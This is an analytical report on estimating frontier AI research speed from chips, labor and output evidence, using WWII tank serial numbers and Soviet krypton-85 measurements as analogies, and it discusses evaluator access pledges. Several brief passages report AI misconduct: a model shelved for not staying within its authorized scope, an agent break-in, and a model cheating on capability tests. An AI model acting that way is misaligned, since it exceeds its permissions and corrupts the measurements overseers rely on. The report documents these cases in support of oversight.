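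*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the forecast's median times add up to well over a century of work for human researchers without AI tools or more computing. The scenario relies on the multipliers to fit that work into 2027.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since corrected a related model that forecast when AI would fully automate coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median date three to five years later. The old version counted labor as an input to progress but left out the computing needed for experiments, and adding it accounted for about a year of the change. The old version also wrongly assumed that improvements would not become harder to find, and a programming error exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The group attributed more of the shift to these corrections than to new evidence about AI.

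### Whether researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so they could look at how companies responded:

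ln(research compute ÷ employees) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of computing) + constant

The elasticity is σ, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The estimate was 2.58, so when pay rises 10% relative to the price of computing, a company uses about 28% more computing per employee. If this estimate is right, researchers can make up for scarce chips fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the raw computing input with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because improving a bigger leading model takes bigger experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

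The two estimates disagree because a unit of computing became cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. As the price of computing fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computing for labor. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-sized experiment rose faster than pay, and companies kept paying it as if they had no alternative.

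The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. As they acknowledge, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. It also means that when the second version holds training compute fixed, research compute is fixed too, and only the number of employees can vary. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing that year went to final training runs, which suggests how much the ratio depends on what counts as training.

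The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing computing. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold at which their theory's prediction changes. Above 1, a growing population of AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of chips, as long as new ideas do not become hard to find too quickly. Below 1, the number of chips limits the useful research effort.

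For comparing two developers, the dispute matters less. Suppose that each has a million H100e and the same staff, but one gives 60% of its chips to research and the other 30%. An outsider who compared their total chips would expect equal progress. One who compared their research compute would expect the first to be twice as productive. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the first developer's research output relative to the second's is

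1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.5) = 1.33

With an elasticity of 2.58 the answer is 1.47, so a large error in the elasticity changes the answer by only a tenth. The result is very different if AI increases labor a hundredfold.

| Change | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the research compute, same labor | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 100 times the labor, same research compute | 1.98 | 35 |

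A single elasticity is also unlikely to apply across such a range. The companies in the data never had 100 times as much labor per chip, and the formula treats a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one as the same kind of input. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

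### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Better AI can help researchers build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three links:

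return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them both grew about threefold a year. The third link is about 6.5, so the condition holds if one more ECI point increases research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain, and they think even fourfold is very likely too high. On these figures, the feedback was not yet strong enough.

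That conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If they improve tenfold while research effort still triples, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the paper's estimate of 9%. An average since early 2025 may also understate the latest models' contribution. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

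Tasks that AI still can't do are another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research a developer could do with unlimited computing, if people had to do the remaining tasks themselves:

maximum research = human labor ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, the developer can at most quadruple what its staff would achieve alone. The maximum rises to 100 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to 10,000 times at 99%. Automating a few more tasks can therefore increase output more than adding many more chips, and an outsider who counts chips will not see that automation.

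Early gains may also be easier than later ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and slows once those branches are bare. Extrapolating from the first hour would overestimate the day's harvest, unless the robot's reach kept growing.

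### More code than progress

Outsiders can easily mistake the large increase in code that developers produce with AI for an equal increase in research speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about half that. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The groups and questions differed, but the figures are lower when people judge the value of the code instead of counting it.

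Studies of other programmers suggest the same. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that, with AI's help, programmers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests (sets of code changes for others to review). A pull request may fix a serious fault or change a comment, so the count is a poor measure of the work's value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build evidently did not speed up as much as writing code. Most of these programmers were not doing AI research, though, and a research group may not need to release anything to benefit from faster coding.

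Anthropic has tried to measure its own research more directly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Despite Claude's larger role, the company has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress.

These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time at all and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go

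1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the real figure could be higher, but checking its work takes time. For Claude's share alone to double the speed of research, it would have to reach 50%.

OpenAI's spending on agents is an even weaker guide to research speed. In Willison's chart, the median researcher's daily spending roughly quadruples between July and late August 2026. Willison guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The increase in spending doesn't show that researchers made four times as many discoveries. They may have used a better and more expensive model, or given it jobs that were not worth doing at the old price.

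### Better models from less computing

Computing capacity can also mislead outsiders who use it to rank finished models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train, although it did better on most tests. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by doing extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than by building a bigger one.

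But GPT-5 is weak evidence against counting research compute. The research behind it probably used more compute than before, even though the final training run used less. OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, and its researchers needed experiments to learn how to train a better model with less compute.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, and had said that V3's final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. Many readers took this to be the full cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had explicitly excluded its earlier research and experiments.

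SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, 24 times as many as the final run used. DeepSeek did not confirm this. If the estimate was right, anyone who inferred DeepSeek's capacity from its published run greatly underestimated it. But 50,000 chips was only about an eighth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so even the high figure would not have led an outsider to expect DeepSeek to catch up with o1 within months.

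OpenAI had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasoned well, so DeepSeek could concentrate on an approach it knew would work. A company that follows another's lead usually runs fewer failed experiments, an advantage that a chip count leaves out. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. Outsiders now had the cost of one more run, but this did not resolve the dispute over how many chips the company had.

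### Why chips still predict progress

Across many models, capability rises steadily with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 6.5, which comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. This figure implies that ten times as much compute adds about 15 points, close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The relationship has held across many orders of magnitude, so an outsider who knows that a developer is about to use ten times as much training compute has good reason to expect a much better model.

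Computing also accounts directly for much of the overall trend. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Measured in logarithms, computing supplied about 58% of the combined growth if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about 40% if they improved tenfold.

Some of the credit that analysts give to algorithms may belong to computing as well, because the same new ideas yield larger gains for developers with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, that compounds to almost 100-fold for a developer with the biggest models and less than eightfold for one with small models.

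Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with a simple formula:

capability = min(algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

Suppose both inputs start at 10, so capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 100 leaves capability at 100, because the developer lacks the computing to use the better algorithms. If training compute then also rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. If AI worked this way, a million AI researchers could make major discoveries, but their employer wouldn't benefit until it had more chips. The real dependence on scale is weaker, but it still counts against any forecast in which AI researchers improve AI indefinitely with the chips they already have.

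The evidence for computing has its own weakness, because developers with more chips have usually also had more money, more staff and later models to learn from. Comparing developers may therefore overstate the effect of chips. Gundlach's result is less exposed to this problem because it compares the same kinds of improvement at different scales.

Even at face value, the relationship is too coarse to rank close competitors. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic had about 82% of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025. If each company's training compute was proportional to its research compute, the expected difference in their models would be

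6.5 × ln(1 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 1.3 ECI points

which is little more than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

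## Checking capacity estimates against evidence of output

A capacity estimate is more useful if an outsider can compare it with evidence of what the program actually produced. Allied analysts learned this in the Second World War. At first they estimated German arms production by adjusting prewar figures using British or American experience, or by working backward from the equipment German units were supposed to have. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, write that neither method was reliable. Secret reports did not help, because analysts could find one to support any rate of output at any plant. In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment instead.

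### Estimating tank production from serial numbers

Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks from 1 up to an unknown total, N, and that an army captures k of them at random. The highest number on a captured tank is m. The N − k tanks that the army has not captured fall into k + 1 gaps: one below the lowest captured number, one above the highest, and one between each neighboring pair. Because the captures are random, all the gaps have the same expected length, (N − k) ÷ (k + 1). The gap above the highest captured number is N − m, so a reasonable estimate of N satisfies

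N − m = (N − k) ÷ (k + 1)

Solving for N gives

N = m + m/k − 1

If the army captures tanks numbered 14, 37, 52, 81 and 90, then m is 90, k is 5, and the estimate is 90 + 18 − 1 = 107. The formula adds the average gap to the highest number. The 85 missing numbers below 90 fall into five gaps that average 17, and 90 + 17 is 107.

An estimate from five captured tanks is very uncertain. If the factory had built more than about 160, there would be less than a 5% chance of capturing five with serial numbers no higher than 90. With 20 captured tanks and the same highest number, that limit falls to just over 100.

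Ruggles and Brodie do not give the formula, but the wartime analysts reasoned in much the same way. To estimate how many molds a German tire maker had, they looked at about 20 tires. The highest mold number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so they estimated 80 molds, while the formula gives 79.85.

After the war, the Allies could compare the tank estimates with the records of the German armaments ministry. The conventional estimates in the table were the combined view of American and British intelligence in August 1942.

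| Tanks per month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for the first month, but within 10% for the second and 5% for the third. The conventional estimates were 4.5 to 8 times actual production. For tires, the serial-number estimate was 175,500 a month in early 1943, and German production averaged 186,100 a month that year. Other Allied estimates ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million.

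The serial numbers on real tanks were less orderly than the formula requires. Each type had its own series, and a new model started at the next round hundred, which left some numbers unused. The analysts noticed that 42% of the Mark II numbers they had collected fell in the first quarter of a block of 100 and only 10% in the last quarter. From this pattern they estimated how much of each block the Germans had used, so that they would not count unused numbers as tanks.

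Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies heard rumors of large-scale production of a new tank, the Panther, but had only two to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and every tire carried the number of its mold. The analysts estimated how many molds the Germans had, asked British manufacturers how many tires a mold could make, and allowed for spares. They concluded that Germany could have been building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The real figure was 276. This capacity estimate was accurate because tire production was running close to capacity, as the analysts had assumed. They also checked it against the ratio of molds to known production for other tanks, which gave a similar answer.

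### When serial numbers mislead

The same analysts badly overestimated production of the V-1 flying bomb. The numbering of complete bombs was too complicated, so they used the serial numbers of components to estimate that Germany had built 18,000 in June and July 1944. Germany had plenty of those components but was short of sheet metal for final assembly, so it had probably built no more than 6,000. The analysts saw that their figures did not fit the number of launches, but they could not explain why.

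They also missed about 1,200 V-2 rockets, because the Germans had numbered the early experimental rockets in a separate series and used them up in tests. Once they estimated only the main series, their error never exceeded 17%.

A biased sample can cause an equally large error. The estimates for assault guns built on tank chassis were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, largely because field teams had neglected to record their markings. One collector had a reputation for favoring Panther tanks. Separate estimates from markings on the guns themselves were at the right level, but the analysts did not adopt them. They dealt better with a bias in their first tire sample, where aircraft tires made up nearly 60% of the sample but only 15% of production because many came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts therefore studied aircraft and truck tires separately.

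A manufacturer can defeat the formula by numbering its products at random or skipping numbers. After 1940 the Germans replaced the names of tank makers with codes, but they kept the serial numbers orderly because they needed them to trace faults and manage spare parts.

### Krypton-85 and Soviet plutonium

Outsiders could measure krypton-85, a gas that escaped when the Soviet Union separated plutonium, although no one could capture a sample of the plutonium itself, as the Allies had done with tanks. Krypton-85 forms when uranium splits in a reactor, and it stays in the fuel rods until a reprocessing plant cuts them up and dissolves them to extract the plutonium. The gas is hard to trap because it reacts with almost nothing, and half of it decays in 10.8 years. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes secret flights in the 1950s in which British bombers collected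 bottles of air over the Soviet Union.

The estimate works by subtraction:

plutonium = (krypton in the air + krypton already decayed − krypton from other sources) ÷ krypton per ton of plutonium

von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986), in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, used published measurements, including samples from ships crossing the Atlantic. After subtracting Western reprocessing and nuclear tests, they attributed 60 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) to the Soviet Union by the end of 1983, give or take 10 million. At 0.43 million curies per metric ton of weapon-grade plutonium, that gives

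60 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 140 metric tons

with an uncertainty of about 25 tons. They treated this as an upper limit, because some of the krypton must have come from fuel that was not used to make plutonium for weapons, such as submarine fuel. The same calculation for the United States gives 110 tons, while better data pointed to about 90.

Subtraction also magnifies errors. Suppose the world total is 180 units, accurate to within 5%, and other countries released exactly 120. The remaining 60 units are then uncertain by 15%.

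The krypton measurements were still valuable because they reflected the Soviet reactors' actual output rather than their capacity. They implied that the Soviet Union had made about 7.4 tons of plutonium a year, give or take 2.8, from mid-1972 to the end of 1983. Von Hippel and colleagues thought this probably meant that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had not cut production.

The ratio of krypton to plutonium depends on the fuel. According to Schoeppner, lightly used fuel from an ordinary power reactor holds at least 32 units of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, while fuel from a heavy-water reactor run to make weapons material holds about 17. An analyst who assumed the wrong reactor could therefore misjudge the amount of plutonium by nearly a factor of two. A country could also release less krypton by storing its fuel for decades before reprocessing or by trapping the gas,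 although no existing plant is believed to trap it routinely.

Finding a small secret plant is now much harder than it was in the 1950s, because decades of reprocessing have raised the level of krypton in the air. Schoeppner estimates that in an area the size of the United States, inspectors would need about 150 air samples a day for a 90% chance of detecting a plant that separates only one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. With 50 samples a day, the chance would be about even. Krypton measurements also can't detect enrichment, which releases no krypton because it splits no atoms, and von Hippel and colleagues could not estimate the Soviet stock of highly enriched uranium.

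### What outsiders can see of AI research

Evidence about AI research is a biased sample because developers largely choose which of their results outsiders see, whereas Germany did not choose which of its tanks the Allies captured.

A released model proves that its developer could build something at least that good by the release date. The evidence arrives late because the developer first has to finish, test and prepare the model. A constant delay matters little for estimating the developer's pace, since releases are then as far apart as finished models. But suppose a developer finishes one model in January and releases it in April, then finishes the next in October and releases it the following April. The releases are 12 months apart but the models were finished only nine months apart, so the developer was working a third faster than its releases suggest.

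GPT-6.1 Astra is an extreme case of such a delay. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. An outsider who watched only releases would have seen nothing after GPT-6 Astra and might have concluded that research was slowing, since a real stall would leave the same gap. Even an outsider who knew about the shelved model would need its test results to judge how large an advance it was. Version numbers do not help, because a developer can assign them however it likes.

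Capability indexes such as the ECI measure the difference in capability between two models. Results can appear quickly when the developer cooperates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 dated September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. METR assessed DeepSeek-R1 without the company's help, and the result came in March 2025, more than a month after the model's release. A developer can raise its scores by training on problems similar to those in the tests, and a model may also cheat. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

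Published methods are better evidence of what a developer has learned, but the developer may wait months to publish or never do so. DeepSeek took eight months to publish the cost of turning V3 into R1. A developer can also publish its minor ideas and keep the important ones secret, so a lack of papers is poor evidence that it has discovered nothing.

Developers could measure their own research speed most directly, since they can see their failed experiments and unreleased models. They can publish the figures within weeks, but they also choose the definition, the starting date and the raters, as Anthropic did for its index of how much research Claude leads. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Such a series is harder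 to distort if the developer commits in advance to a fixed test and a regular schedule.

Outside evaluators can check such claims if the developer gives them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information about trends in the pace of progress. This comes closer to direct evidence of research speed than any release does. But METR did not publish the report until May, and the developers approved which confidential details it could include.

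### What the evaluator pledges had produced by December

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because problems such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents arise much earlier in development.

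Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That objection applies less to METR, which takes no payment for its assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says that the company has started giving METR employee-like access and that METR will publish its results.

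Accounts differ on how much control Anthropic and OpenAI wanted over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

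On November 16, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models secretly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal safety tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

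This access is narrower than an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview and gave METR a smaller scope than METR had proposed. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but concluded that it did not meet the September pledge.

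The terms do make some distortion visible. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

By the end of November, the pledges had produced real access at both companies and a promise of public reports, but little that an outsider could use to estimate research speed. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and Apollo's will run until at least mid-March 2027. Anthropic says information about its computing and training is too commercially sensitive to publish. If a developer asked them to study the pace of research, evaluators who see that information could still publish a conclusion.

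### Revising an estimate of research speed

The following example uses an imaginary developer and illustrative numbers to combine a capacity estimate with output evidence. An analyst wants to know how fast the developer's research is moving this year, counting last year's speed as 1. For each factor in the chain from capacity to output, the analyst estimates the change since last year as a range, which the analyst believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

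| Change since last year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity (all chips) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Allocation (share for research) | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Utilization (share of those chips in use) | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Yield (progress per working research chip) | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.2 |
| **Research speed** | **0.93** | **1.8** | **3.5** |

Multiplying the four low values gives 0.56, and multiplying the four high values gives 5.8. That range is too wide if the factors vary independently, because all four are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The analyst can instead take the natural logarithm of each range, find half its width, and combine the four results:

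√(0.24² + 0.23² + 0.16² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.66

The range then runs from 1.8 ÷ e^0.66 to 1.8 × e^0.66, or 0.93 to 3.5. An analyst who multiplied only the central values would report 1.8, and readers would not learn that research might have slowed. Even a perfect count of the chips would narrow the range only to about 1.0 to 3.3, because most of the uncertainty is in the yield.

Next comes the output evidence. The developer's best released model scores 17 ECI points higher than the one a year earlier, and it took four times as much training compute. At the rate used earlier, the extra compute accounts for 6.5 × ln 4, or about 9 points. As with krypton, the analyst attributes the remainder to the unseen source, in this case 8 points to better research. That corresponds to algorithms e^(8 ÷ 6.5), or about 3.4, times as efficient. If they improved threefold last year, research speed is now

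ln 3.4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The scores could be wrong by two points either way. The developer might also be holding back a model that is up to four points better for the same training compute, although it had no such lead a year ago. Research may therefore account for 6 to 14 points, which gives a speed between 0.84 and 1.96, with a geometric mean of 1.28.

To combine the two estimates, the analyst averages their logarithms and gives more weight to the narrower range:

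ln(speed) = (ln 1.8 ÷ 0.66² + ln 1.28 ÷ 0.42²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.66² + 1 ÷ 0.42²) ≈ 0.35

The revised speed is about 1.4, with a range of 1.0 to 2.0. This treats the two estimates as independent, though they are not quite. If the analyst has overestimated the growth in chips and inferred training compute from it, the capacity estimate is too high and the output estimate too low, so averaging cancels part of the error. If the two ranges had barely overlapped, the analyst should have looked for the wrong assumption instead of averaging, as the Allied analysts could have done when the gun markings contradicted their figures for assault guns.

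Now suppose an embedded evaluator tests the unreleased model and reports that it is three points better than the released one. This replaces the analyst's guess that the lead is between zero and four points. With the same two-point error in the scores, the output evidence gives a speed between 1.26 and 1.82, and the combined range narrows to about 1.3 to 1.8. One published score has halved the remaining uncertainty, on a logarithmic scale, without revealing how many chips the developer has or how it trained the model.
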